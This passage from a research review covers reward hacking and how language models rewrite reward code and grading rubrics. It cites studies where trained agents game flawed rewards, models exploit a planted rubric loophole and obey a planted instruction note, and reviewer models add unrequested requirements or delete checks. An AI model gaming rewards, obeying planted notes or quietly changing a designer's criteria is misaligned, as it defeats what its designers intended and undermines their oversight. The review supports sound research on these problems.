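| pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented disaster in every task, but in the pandemic task it closed only about 11% of the gap between the trusted policy and training on the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same trusted policy as their reference in that task, and their repaired reward did better than keeping the trained policy close to the trusted one. Keeping a policy close to a reference requires a good reference, but their method uses the reference only as a contrast, so it can be poor. An untrained reference policy gave largely the same results. The repair does need a starting reward that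 is at least partly right, and it failed in the tomato garden when it started from a random one.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the earlier study chose the strength of its penalty using the true reward, which a designer could not do. They also found that the earlier study's policies still visited situations the trusted policy never did, because the network that estimates the difference between the policies had too little training. Their method trains the robot against the worst true reward that the correlation allows. In the example with r at 0.6, their bound guarantees a gain of 0.6, which is exactly the true gain, instead of 0.33.

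A designer without a trusted policy could use examples of honest behaviour. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) first train an agent on such examples. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the program trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It discards the experience if the first copy's behaviour scores worse under the agent's current estimates. In seven tasks, this method did about as well as training on the true reward. For the four grid worlds, however, the researchers collected the examples in a copy of the environment with the loophole removed, which required knowing about the loophole in advance.

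### What the judge has to see

Preference-Based Reward Repair does not require anyone to know the loophole in advance, because training on the flawed reward drives the robot towards it and the judge then sees the result. But the loophole has to exist where the robot practises. If every bay in the practice hall is at floor level, the judge will never see a parcel fall off a ledge. Inverse reward design has an advantage here because it would leave the robot uncertain about ledges and therefore cautious around them.

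The failure must also turn up in the recorded runs, and the judge must be able to recognise it. If a parcel breaks inside an undamaged box, the ledge run just looks like a fast delivery. If the judge prefers it to the gentle run, her preference agrees with the original reward, and L⁺ then works against any later correction of that reward. More comparisons would average out random mistakes, but not a mistake she makes every time.

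Her interests can also affect her judgements. A shift manager whose bonus depends on delivery times might prefer the ledge even after opening the boxes, and the program would fit g to that preference just as it would to the designer's.

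## What happens when language models rewrite reward code?

Preference-Based Reward Repair keeps the designer's reward and adds a learned correction. A language model can instead rewrite the program that computes the reward, adding terms and changing weights much as a designer does by trial and error. This needs no comparisons from people, provided that software can score the policies each version produces. The score determines which rewrites are kept.

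### The loop that began with Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, introduced a loop that most later systems follow. Their program gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It then repeats five steps:

1. The model writes 16 reward functions in Python, each made of several named components.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
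3. A fitness function scores each policy, for example by how often it completes the task.
4. The program keeps the reward whose policy scored highest and summarises in text how its components and the fitness changed during training.
5. The model reads the summary and writes 16 revisions of that reward.

One search goes round five times and so tries 80 rewards. The aim is to find

R* = argmax F(A(R))

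where A(R) is the policy that the learner produces from the reward R, and F is the fitness function. This is Singh and colleagues' distinction between reward and fitness again, with a language model in place of their exhaustive search.

In one published example, a robot hand must turn an object to a target orientation. The first version of the reward added the distance between the fingertips and the object, so it rewarded the fingers for staying away. A revision replaced this with a term that rises as the fingers get closer. It also added a component named "angular velocity penalty", which applies when the object spins faster than 0.5. But the penalty shrinks as the speed rises, the opposite of what a designer would expect from the name. Before weighting, it is 0.61 at a speed of 0.6 and only 0.007 at 1.5. The loop evaluates code only by the policy it produces, so an oddity like this can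 survive if the policy scores well.

Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the researchers who designed the tasks 83% of the time, with an average improvement of 52%. The learning algorithm kept settings that suited the human rewards, which if anything gave those rewards an advantage. But Eureka selected its rewards using the same fitness function that was used to compare them with the human rewards.

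Ma and colleagues also found that most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones. A few correlated negatively and still produced much better policies. In this scheme the fitness function is the specification and the reward is only a training signal, so these differences are less alarming than they would be if the human reward were the original specification.

Eureka can start from a human reward, and on the tasks where Ma and colleagues tried this, it did better than either the human reward or a search from scratch. But it can also delete a requirement that the designer included in her reward and left out of her fitness function, which may surprise her if she thinks of the reward as the specification. Suppose the warehouse reward includes a small penalty for hard braking, which she added after seeing parcels slide around, but her fitness function counts only deliveries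 that avoid the walkway. If a revision without the braking penalty makes more of these deliveries, the loop will keep that revision.

### Later ways of searching

Eureka keeps only the best reward from each round. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can trap the search in a mediocre design. Its program stores every reward in a tree, where each branch is one line of revisions, and favors extending branches that have high scores or have been explored little. Early scores on hard tasks are often close to zero, so the program also has the language model estimate how likely each reward is to produce an expert-level policy. REvolve, another successor to Eureka, keeps several populations of rewards and combines rewards within the same population.

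In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep a pool of reusable reward components. If every new version scores too far below the best so far, the program restores the previous pool. They report gains of 25.2% in locomotion and 6.6% in manipulation over strong alternatives.

This rollback protects the score, so it would not undo an edit that makes the robot deliver more parcels by breaking some of them. A similar concern applies to how the program credits components, which depends partly on the correlation between a component's value and the policy's performance during training. A component that rewards the robot for putting parcels down gently may not correlate with the delivery rate, and would then earn little credit from this source. The rest of the credit comes from the language model's own rating, which might keep the component in use.

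### Eight candidates for one button

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs 14 such methods in a common framework, and illustrates the loop with a real run in which a simulated robot arm from Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks, had to press a button. The language model wrote eight rewards, all of which passed the code checks. After a million training steps with each reward, the best policy succeeded on 89% of attempts and the worst on none. The program kept the best reward and showed the model how that reward's components for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The model then revised the reward.

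The particular reward a language model writes affects success much more in some tasks than in others. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* trained agents on every combination of five rewards and five random seeds. In a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success. For a hopping robot, it accounted for about 7%. Both estimates are rough because there were only 25 runs per task.

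One of the bad reward functions in the grid world gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this reward and completed the task only about 5% of the time.

If the quality of a first draft varies this much, generating more drafts might help as much as revising one. The BIRD paper tested this by having Eureka write 16 candidates per task and varying how many it wrote in each round. On seven of ten Meta-World tasks, the split made little difference. On three harder tasks, writing all 16 in a single round did worst, so feedback from training seems to help mainly when the first drafts don't already solve the task.

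### Scored by the benchmark or judged from video

Methods like Eureka need a score that software can compute. Others instead use a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. RDA, for example, has such a model divide the instruction into subtasks and rate frames from each policy's runs against them. The search does not use the benchmark's score. A warehouse designer could use such a method without writing a fitness function, but the model would have to detect a broken parcel from still images.

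*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six reward-design methods on 21 tasks from Meta-World, MuJoCo (simple simulated bodies), Assistax (care robots) and HumanoidBench (humanoid robots). Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards, and each search trained 40 policies, except CARD searches, which trained four. REvolve did best overall, trailing RDA only on HumanoidBench. No other method was consistently better than the rest.

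The original REvolve ranks policies by people's preferences between videos, because it was meant for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to quantify. The comparison used an automated version that ranked policies by a numerical signal from the benchmark. REvolve's lead is therefore evidence that it searches well, but not that it captures what people want.

The researchers also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, adding each to whichever of Eureka, RDA and CARD it suited. Only four clearly helped:

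- testing the version of a policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
- summarising the feedback before the model reads it
- using task success as the fitness function
- letting the model see the last four turns of the conversation

Many plausible ideas had no clear effect, including advice on reward design and separate feedback on each component. In the original Eureka experiments, by contrast, scores fell by 28.6% when the model received only fitness values, without component values. The language models and tasks were different, so each result may hold in its own setting.

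The researchers combined a few simple choices to produce two methods that ranked above all six. One of them, ERA-U, relies on a vision-language judge and does not use the benchmark's score during a search. But the researchers chose its settings by comparing 24 configurations on actual task success, so the score still influenced its design. The ranking held when they left out the tasks used in development.

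### Better policies without closer rewards

An appendix reports the EPIC distance between the best reward from each round and the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never saw. EPIC distance measures how differently two rewards guide behaviour. On Meta-World, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the benchmark's reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards.

Revising the reward code improved the policies but did not bring the rewards closer to the benchmark designer's. Over five rounds on Meta-World, each method's average distance from the designer's reward rose slightly, by at most 0.06. Among 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Closeness to the designer's reward was almost uncorrelated with the benchmark score (−0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on MuJoCo).

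These figures don't show how far a reward moved from one round to the next. Two rewards that are both 0.2 from the reference may be up to 0.4 from each other, so a reward could change a lot while the line stays flat. The measurement also used only situations that a competent policy visits, so it could miss a difference that matters once a new policy goes somewhere else, as with the recorded runs that never went behind the service door.

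### What two people saw

A higher score matters only if it reflects behaviour the designer wants. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a check in which two of its authors rated 257 clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They used five-point scales to rate whether the policy had completed its task and, on most clips, how natural it looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark's scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

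| Tasks | Clips | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The correlations for Assistax and HumanoidBench are both low, but for different reasons. In the care tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark because they often could not see whether the tool was touching the patient. For those tasks, measuring contact is probably more reliable than having a person watch a video.

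On HumanoidBench, policies did much worse with the raters than on the benchmark's reward. That reward is based on upright posture and forward speed for walking, and on low posture and forward speed for crawling. Nine of the 67 policies received more than 75% of the available reward, but the raters judged all nine unnatural, and some flailed frantically. To check that the fault lay in the benchmark's reward, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and both received comparable rewards.

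This did not require a language model to distort the task, because the loop optimized for the benchmark's objective, which was itself flawed.

The simulated care robot that pressed on a patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons is a clearer failure than an odd gait. The Assistax benchmark includes a separate reward that represents the patient's preferences, and the robot scored poorly on it. The search did not use this reward, which could have exposed the problem.

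There were only two raters, and both knew what the study was about. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 on 24 shared clips) but less well on naturalness (0.54 on 17). The HumanoidBench result also covers only two tasks. But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings there were the lowest possible, so more raters would probably still have judged those policies unnatural. The designer might not mind unnatural movement, though, such as a warehouse robot driving backwards, as long as the robot delivers the parcels intact.

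Replacing the benchmark with a vision-language judge would not have solved the problem. For low-scoring policies, the judge's ratings and the human ratings both differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average. For high-scoring policies, the judge's gap grew to about 0.42, while the human gap stayed the same. The judge was therefore least reliable when choosing among good policies, which a search must do in its later rounds. It also rated clips that did not show the relevant outcome, until people noticed and refilmed them.

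### Checking a reward before training

Training a policy on every candidate is expensive, so some systems try to reject bad rewards beforehand. CARD, by Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, keeps runs from earlier rounds and checks that a revised reward ranks the successful ones above the failures. Let G(τ) be the discounted reward of a run τ, and |τ| its number of steps. The strict condition is

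min G(τ)/|τ| over successes > max G(τ)/|τ| over failures

CARD allows some mistakes, with a threshold of 80%. If a reward fails, the program skips training and shows the model examples of the runs that the reward misranked.

On 10 of 12 manipulation tasks, CARD's policies did about as well as or better than policies trained on expert-written rewards. CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) per task, while Eureka used 663,000. But on two of nine tasks, performance dropped considerably after a third revision. Sun and colleagues suggest that once a reward is good, further edits may introduce unwanted changes.

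Dividing by the number of steps weakens the check. Sun and colleagues do this because successful runs end early, so a long failure can otherwise collect more reward. But that gives a learner that maximises total reward an incentive to prolong the failure. In the earlier pacing example, delivering the parcel earned 4.6 in two steps, and pacing forever earned about 5.3. If the robot paces for 100 steps, the averages per step are 2.3 for the delivery and 0.05 for the pacing. The reward passes CARD's check easily, although its best policy never delivers the parcel. CARD would reveal the problem only after training a policy on that reward.

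The check also never compares two successes. A delivery that breaks the parcel still counts as successful, so a reward can rank it above a gentle delivery and pass.

While developing ERA-U, the BIRD researchers tried a similar safeguard, which checked that each reward scored an expert policy higher than a random one. It rejected none of about 600 candidates, and they removed it.

### Racing with good manners

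A fitness function is particularly hard to write when the task includes good sportsmanship. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked for an agent that wins races in a video game while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Their system replaces the fitness function with a vision-language model that compares the trained agents in pairs, using video and data from the game. A person then comments in writing on the winner.

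The system also has a filter. In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten rewards, and the filter passes on the five that agree best with the preferences collected so far. If a reward agrees with P of n past preferences, its alignment is

σ = (2P − n) / n

which ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. When the researchers tested the filter afterwards, it predicted which agents the judge would prefer only once it had about 100 preferences. Each round supplied ten, so the filter had at most 30 in the final round. They concluded that it was unlikely to have helped much.

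The judge was more useful. It agreed with human experts on 74% of pairs, close to the 79% agreement among the experts. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%.

The researchers ran each version of the system ten times. They counted an agent as valid if it spent no more time in collisions or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. GT Sophy is an earlier agent that outraced top human players, and experts had refined its reward over time.

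| Version | Valid agents | Agents that placed higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| full system, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| one reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| full system, with a model's comments instead | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the human comments did far more harm than removing the filter and the judge. Without them, performance varied more and more from round to round, and the agents probably lost most of their validity by colliding too often or leaving the track. The comments came from one of the researchers, who knew the game well, so another user might get worse results.

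All 200 rewards from the full system had terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the track, which suggests that including a requirement is easier than giving it the right weight. The researchers adjusted the weights of two weaker rewards until they correlated almost perfectly with the best one. In one case, the new agent finished higher in its races but collided more, so rewards that agree closely on sampled runs can still differ on an important requirement.

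### Telling the model what went wrong

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats a bad reward as something to debug. After a short training run, software checks the average reward and the success rate. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, it warns the language model of reward hacking. If both are below 0.1, it warns that the reward is too weak to guide learning. The language model can revise the reward up to three times.

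The results looked impressive in two grid worlds with keys and locked doors. The table gives success rates after full training, averaged over ten runs.

| Feedback to the model | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| none, first draft only | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| success rate and reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| the same, plus a fixed list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| the same, plus automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

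Without any added reward, the agents succeeded on 2.3% and 11.7% of attempts. With a hand-written reward, the success rate was 100% on DoorKey but only 29.2% on KeyCorridor.

The fixed list seems to explain much of the improvement. The further gain from the warnings could not be distinguished from chance. A stricter test gave three language models the same list before they wrote their first drafts, then compared those drafts with their revisions. The average change ranged from a loss of 5.6 percentage points to a gain of 15.7, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A simpler search, with two drafts and two revisions but no warnings, averaged slightly higher than the diagnostic method on DoorKey and higher by a wider margin on KeyCorridor, though these differences were also uncertain.

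False warnings of reward hacking can do harm. In a test with three runs, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. On simulated running and hopping, the warning was wrong in every round. The environment doesn't define success in these tasks, so the software always recorded a success rate of zero alongside rewards of around 2,000, and reported this as reward hacking. The model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. Replacing the rule with one based on falling rewards stopped these false alarms but did not reliably improve results.

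### Weighing the gains

Without these loops, a person would usually edit the reward by hand, which doesn't guarantee that it matches what the designer meant. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, people with experience in reinforcement learning often wrote rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, even on a tiny grid. The loop tests every reward by training a policy on it, so it can catch such mistakes if they lower the score.

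It also lets the designer state her goal more simply. "Count the deliveries that avoid the walkway" is easier to write correctly than a reward that guides the robot step by step. If she keeps that measure fixed, rewriting the reward cannot change what the loop selects for.

But searching over many rewards can make an omission from the measure matter more. Suppose the measure counts only deliveries completed in a fixed time, and rough handling is faster, so rough policies complete 90% of their deliveries and gentle ones 85%. If each reward is equally likely to produce a rough or a gentle policy, a designer who writes one reward has a 50% chance of getting a gentle policy. A loop that keeps the best-scoring of eight will choose a gentle policy only if all eight are gentle, a 1 in 256 chance. So a better search makes her less likely to get good behaviour by luck.

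She can reduce this risk by adding broken parcels to the score once she knows about them, or by commenting on what she sees. The Eureka study tested the second option. Ma and colleagues acknowledged that a fitness function may not fully match human intent, and had a person guide the revisions of a running humanoid's reward in words. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting agent with videos of the one Eureka had produced from the fitness function alone. A large majority preferred the human-guided agent, which ran more steadily but slightly slower, so a search based only on speed would have rejected it.

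The BIRD researchers expect the gap between scores and natural behaviour to widen as these methods improve, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback. They did not systematically vary the model that wrote the rewards, so their experiments do not test this prediction.

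## What happens when language models rewrite grading rubrics?

Eureka and its successors can rewrite a reward freely because they use a separate, fixed fitness function to choose which version to keep. Essays, medical answers and security reports usually have no such function. The rubric is the objective, so a language model that edits it is editing the designer's specification.

A model may work from the rubric, a judge may use it to accept or reject finished work, or a training algorithm may turn the judge's scores into rewards. In each case, the effect of an edit depends on how the scores combine. The warehouse rubric adds up points, so a superfluous criterion worth 1 point out of 10 lowers a good run's score by at most 1 point. Many other rubrics are checklists of yes-or-no questions, and an output passes only if every answer is yes, so one superfluous check can cause good work to be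 rejected. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, independently, only 0.95¹⁰ of good outputs pass, or about 60%.

Adding a check to such a list is a refinement, and deleting one is a weakening.

### Repairing a loophole after using it

The most encouraging results come from Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*. His method has four steps:

1. The model does a task with a flawed rubric in front of it.
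2. It explains its response by criticising it against that rubric.
3. It writes a new version of the rubric, with the whole exchange so far in view.
4. It does the task again under the new version.

Gallego proposes that once a model has exploited a loophole and explained why the result deserves a high score, it has the evidence it needs to find and remove the loophole.

In the first experiment, five language models each did 48 creative writing tasks under rubrics for writing style. Gallego added a fragment of code to each rubric, disguised as part of the grader's internal workings, according to which any text containing an arbitrary word would get top marks. For a review of the film *Zootopia* the word was "exorbitant", and Claude Sonnet 4 praised the "exorbitant fertility" of the film's images. The trap word appeared in between 36% and 71% of each model's first responses, and in 59% on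 average. After the models had revised their rubrics, the average fell to 3%. Telling the models not to exploit the rubric lowered it only to about 42%.

In the second experiment, two coding agents modified a version of the game *Pokémon Red*. Gallego planted a note in the file that holds an agent's standing instructions. One version of the note claimed that a benchmark measured whether the agent always ended its texts with two exclamation marks. The agents obeyed notes of this kind in 11 of 16 runs, but in none after they had rewritten the file.

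The repairs did not seem to harm the writing. Another model graded the responses against the original rubrics, without the planted code. The average score rose for four of the five models and stayed the same for the fifth.

It is less clear why the method worked. The planted code carried a warning that it was internal and not for release, and the prompt for the third step asked for a version of the rubric to use with other language models. A model could therefore have left the code out because of the warning, without recognising it as a loophole. Gallego did not test rewriting the rubric without exploiting the loophole first, so the experiments do not show that this step made any difference. The writing prompt also told the models to maximise their score, so using the trap word was arguably what the user had asked for.

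Removing the trap can also introduce other changes. In the *Zootopia* example, the revised rubric begins by asking for movie reviews that focus on the film's photography, which was a detail of that one task. Gallego suggests reusing a revised rubric for similar tasks, but reusing this one would put a review of the acting at a disadvantage.

### Reviewing a rubric with no planted loophole

In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve rubrics that contained no deliberately hidden traps. In their main experiment, an AI agent inspects a company's cloud storage and other online systems and reports security problems. The experiment uses 12 invented environments, each with two main problems and several minor ones that a report may leave out. In one environment, anyone on the internet can read a folder of payroll files, and the system keeps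 no log of who has done so. A correct report mentions both problems, but it does not have to mention that some of the storage lacks protection against accidental deletion, or explain how to fix anything.

Asgari and colleagues wrote nine reports for each environment, 108 in all, of which 36 were correct and 72 were flawed. Sixty of the flawed reports missed a problem, invented one, gave the wrong location for one or exaggerated the consequences of one. The other 12, called *unanticipated omissions*, were correct reports that became incomplete when the researchers added one more real problem to the environment, such as access keys left unchanged for 400 days. The models that later revised the rubrics did not see these additions.

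A judge model answered each check with yes or no, and a report had to pass every check. In a preliminary test on 72 of the reports, the choice of judge made little difference. With each of three judges, 96–100% of the correct reports passed all six checks written by a person, and 0–4% passed all 12 written by a model. Nearly all the model-written checks that correct reports failed required something the task did not, such as advice on closing the payroll folder.

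The revision experiment started from two rubrics. The hand-written rubric passed 97% of the correct reports and caught every flawed report except the 12 unanticipated omissions. The other rubric began as a model's draft that passed only 6% of the correct reports. Claude Opus 5.5 revised this draft once, after seeing 36 reports from four of the environments, each labeled "pass" or "fail", along with the judge's answers. The revised version, called the *label-taught* rubric, passed 83% of the correct reports and caught all the flawed ones. Opus worked out from the labels that repair advice was optional, and it added an open-ended coverage check that the report mentioned every other real weakness in the environment.

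Three Anthropic models (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, all version 5.5) then revised both rubrics for four rounds without labels. The prompt told them to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. In one variant, Opus had to keep the number of checks fixed, and in another it could only delete and merge them.

| Revision | Hand-written rubric: correct reports passed | Label-taught rubric: unanticipated omissions caught |
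|---|---|---|
| none | 97% | 100% |
| Opus, first run | 6% | 25% |
| Opus, second run | 11% | 8% |
| Sonnet | 64% | 25% |
| Haiku | 6% | 67% |
| Opus, fixed number of checks | 72% | 17% |
| Opus, only deleting or merging | 100% | 100% |

### Added requirements

The models changed the hand-written rubric mainly by adding requirements. In both of Opus's free runs, the number of checks that required repair advice rose from 1 to 13 across the 12 environments. In the payroll environment, one of the final rubrics also required the report to mention a second missing log and at least one gap in the protection against deletion. All three correct reports failed each of these requirements. Most of the damage came early, since by the second round Opus's rubrics passed only 6% and 11% of the correct reports.

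After the revision, the judge rejected almost every report. Measuring only the flawed reports would have made the revision look like a success, because the share caught rose from 83% to 99%, including 11 of the 12 unanticipated omissions. In the payroll environment, the judge rejected the report that left out the old access keys because the report gave no repair advice and left out minor problems, not because the keys were missing.

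A soundness proof like AutoSpec's would not have prevented this, because a method that outputs only refinements can still add any number of checks. In this experiment, the added checks caused most of the harm, although the models also rewrote many existing ones.

The models' error was partly understandable. Their instructions required incomplete reports to fail but did not specify what a complete report had to contain. A security consultant might well expect a report to recommend repairs. The hand-written rubric mostly did not require such recommendations, and the models, which were instructed to look for gaps, treated this as one.

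### A check that seemed to do nothing

The label-taught rubric changed in the opposite direction. Opus deleted the coverage check in nearly every environment, and in one note called it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet usually kept the check but replaced the open question with a list of the items it expected. Haiku also kept the check, but in several environments it added that no further weakness existed, so the judge should normally answer yes.

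These edits were hard to notice. Under Opus, the rubric still passed 78% and 81% of the correct reports, compared with 83% at the start. It missed the unanticipated omissions but still caught all 60 of the other flawed reports.

Given the information Opus had, deleting the coverage check was reasonable. The environments it was given contained no further weakness, so the judge would have answered yes to the check for every report. In the payroll environment, Opus criticized the check's example for hinting at problems with keys that did not exist. The example described a problem from the labelled reports, but Opus no longer had those reports when it reviewed the rubric. The warehouse designer would face the same risk if a program deleted "off_walkway" because no recorded run had come near the walkway.

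Restricting Opus to deleting and merging checks shortened both rubrics and preserved their results. For example, Opus merged the check that a report identifies the payroll folder with the check that it names the right storage account. Opus kept the coverage check, but the restriction would have allowed it to delete that check too, and Asgari and colleagues ran this version only once from each starting rubric.

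### Replications with human labels

The researchers had decided themselves which security reports were correct, so they repeated the experiment on two public datasets labeled by human annotators. In SummEdits, annotators marked summaries of conversations as consistent or inconsistent with what people said. In RAGTruth, annotators marked any claims in model-written answers and news summaries that the source did not support.

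For each dataset, Opus first revised a general rubric using some of the labels, then reviewed the revised rubric in two rounds without the labels. The table gives results on other items from the same datasets. Each cell shows the share of good outputs that passed, followed by the share of flawed outputs that the rubric caught.

| Rubric | SummEdits | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| label-taught | 78%, 82% | 71%, 89% |
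| after free revision | 59%, 86% | 48%, 95% |
| after revision with a fixed number of checks | 61%, 86% | 52%, 93% |
| after deleting and merging only | 71%, 86% | 70%, 88% |

Opus's notes show that it reversed what had been learned from the labels. The SummEdits annotators had accepted summaries that gave a reasonable reading of a conversation, and the rubric learned from their labels allowed this. In its review, Opus changed "a reasonable reading" to "clearly implied". The rubric learned from the RAGTruth labels excused slight errors in unimportant details. Opus removed this exemption, arguing that a misquoted number is unfaithful even in a minor detail.

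On RAGTruth, the stricter rubrics caught 53 of 56 unfaithful outputs, up from 50, but passed only 27 of 56 faithful ones, down from 40. Many readers would agree with Opus about misquoted numbers, but a designer who wanted the annotators' standard would have lost far more than she gained.

Deleting and merging was again the mildest option. On SummEdits it still lost four consistent summaries because the merged checks were longer and stricter in practice, although a loss that small could be due to chance.

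All the revisers and judges in this study were Claude models. Other models might not share the preference for repair advice, and might drift less or in another direction. The samples are also small. With 12 unanticipated omissions, one report changes the catch rate by 8 percentage points. But the drop in correct reports passed, from 35 to 2, is far too large to be noise.

### Why the two studies disagree

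Gallego's models had to find something visibly out of place. Code that rewards the word "exorbitant" does not belong in a style rubric, so a model can detect the flaw from the text alone. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the text did not specify whether repair advice was optional or how much imprecision was acceptable, so the models relied on their own assumptions about what makes a good report.

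The prompts also differed. Gallego asked for a new version of the rubric, while Asgari and colleagues told the models to look for gaps and uncaught flaws, which invites additions. They did not test a neutral prompt, so it is hard to tell how much of the drift came from the wording. Their prompt is realistic, however, since people who ask a model to review a rubric usually want it to find problems.

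The studies also measured results differently. Gallego counted a known defect and had a model grade the final writing. He did not check whether the revised rubrics accepted and rejected the same texts as the originals, so he could have missed an added requirement that his writers met easily. Asgari and colleagues had a label for every output, so they could see errors in both directions.

But in the same study, a single revision based on 36 labels raised the share of correct security reports that passed from 6% to 83%. It used the same model and nearly the same prompt that later caused the drift. The difference was that the labels gave Opus evidence of what the graders wanted, which the test reports it wrote for itself did not.

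### Why rubrics change during training

Asgari and colleagues revised rubrics between gradings. Other systems revise them while a model is learning from them, and the reason lies in how the learning works. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, often eight. The algorithm then compares each response's reward r with the group:

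advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage, meaning a reward above the group's average, more likely and the others less likely. If all eight responses in a group satisfy a criterion, it raises every reward and the average by the same amount, so it doesn't change any advantage. Researchers call such a criterion *saturated*. As the model improves, more of the rubric becomes saturated and stops guiding it, so someone has to find new differences between the responses to reward.

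An unwanted criterion also has a different effect here. If none of eight security reports gives repair advice, a criterion requiring it has no effect on training, whereas in a checklist it would cause all eight to be rejected. But once one report includes such advice, its reward rises above the average, and the algorithm makes the advice more likely. The designer would see the model gradually start to give advice that nobody had asked for, rather than a sudden wave of rejected reports.

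Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the model together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Four systems from 2026 take different precautions:

- EvoRubric, by Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubric*, adds criteria to a permanent set.
- RARE, by Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, replaces only saturated criteria.
- RACE, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, trains a model to write rubrics that separate responses more clearly.
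- AMARIS, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, lets a model make any edit but gives it a record of past edits.

| System | What stays fixed | What may change | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoRubric | original criteria, judge, checker of new criteria | up to 10 extra criteria per prompt | audit of criteria, comparison of responses |
| RARE | all unsaturated criteria, number of criteria, maximum scores | up to 3 saturated criteria at a time | comparison of scripts |
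| RACE | judge | the whole rubric | none |
| AMARIS | the stated training goal | any criterion or weight | none |

### Adding criteria to a fixed core

In EvoRubric, one model writes both the responses and the new criteria. It earns a reward for criteria that pass a validity check, distinguish between the current responses, and agree with other sets of proposed criteria about which responses are better. A frozen copy of the model from before training checks validity.

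One published example uses a question about how to store insulin. The original criteria covered temperature, sunlight and the usual 28-day limit for opened insulin. The responses differed on finer points, so the model added criteria about two things a patient would probably want to know: some types of insulin last up to 56 days, and cloudy insulin should be rolled gently instead of shaken.

Of the four groups, only Guan and colleagues had people inspect the criteria themselves. Three annotators with experience of medical rubrics checked the criteria for 20 prompts after each of four passes through the training data. They counted a criterion as invalid if, for example, it was medically wrong, repeated an existing one or demanded irrelevant formatting. In the smaller of two models, the invalid share rose from 2 of 185 criteria (1%) after the first pass to 8 of 157 (5%) after the fourth. Without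 the validity checker, the share rose from 12% to 39%. The checker slowed the increase but did not stop it, and it agreed with the annotators on only 78.5% of its decisions.

A designer may not want a criterion even if it is valid. For example, repair advice in a security report is neither false nor irrelevant, so this kind of audit might well accept it.

HealthBench gives better evidence about intent because it grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. The smaller model scored 45.1 on questions kept out of training, compared with 38.9 for a model trained on fixed rubrics. In this case, changing the rubric brought the answers closer to what physicians had asked for. Starting from expert-written criteria instead of the model's own made no clear difference to the final score.

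The annotators also compared answers to 50 medical questions from EvoRubric and from a system with a separate, untrained criterion writer, without knowing which system had written which answer. Overall, they preferred EvoRubric's answer on 42% of the questions and the other system's on 28%, with ties on the rest. EvoRubric did best on conciseness and relevance. It lost more often than it won on completeness (28% against 20%), which could matter to someone asking for medical advice.

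### Replacing criteria that everyone meets

RARE edits only criteria on which all eight current responses have full marks. GPT-5.4 compares the responses and writes replacement criteria, and a judge then rescores the same responses. The other criteria keep their wording and scores, so the edit cannot affect those that still distinguish between responses.

But a requirement can still matter even when every output meets it. Once RARE replaces a criterion, the model no longer loses reward for violating it. If every warehouse run stayed off the walkway, for example, RARE could replace that criterion with one about smooth driving, and the robot would have no incentive to stay off the walkway. Tian and colleagues tested for this kind of relapse and found that later outputs still largely met the earlier requirements. However, their outputs were film scripts, where an occasional relapse does little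 harm.

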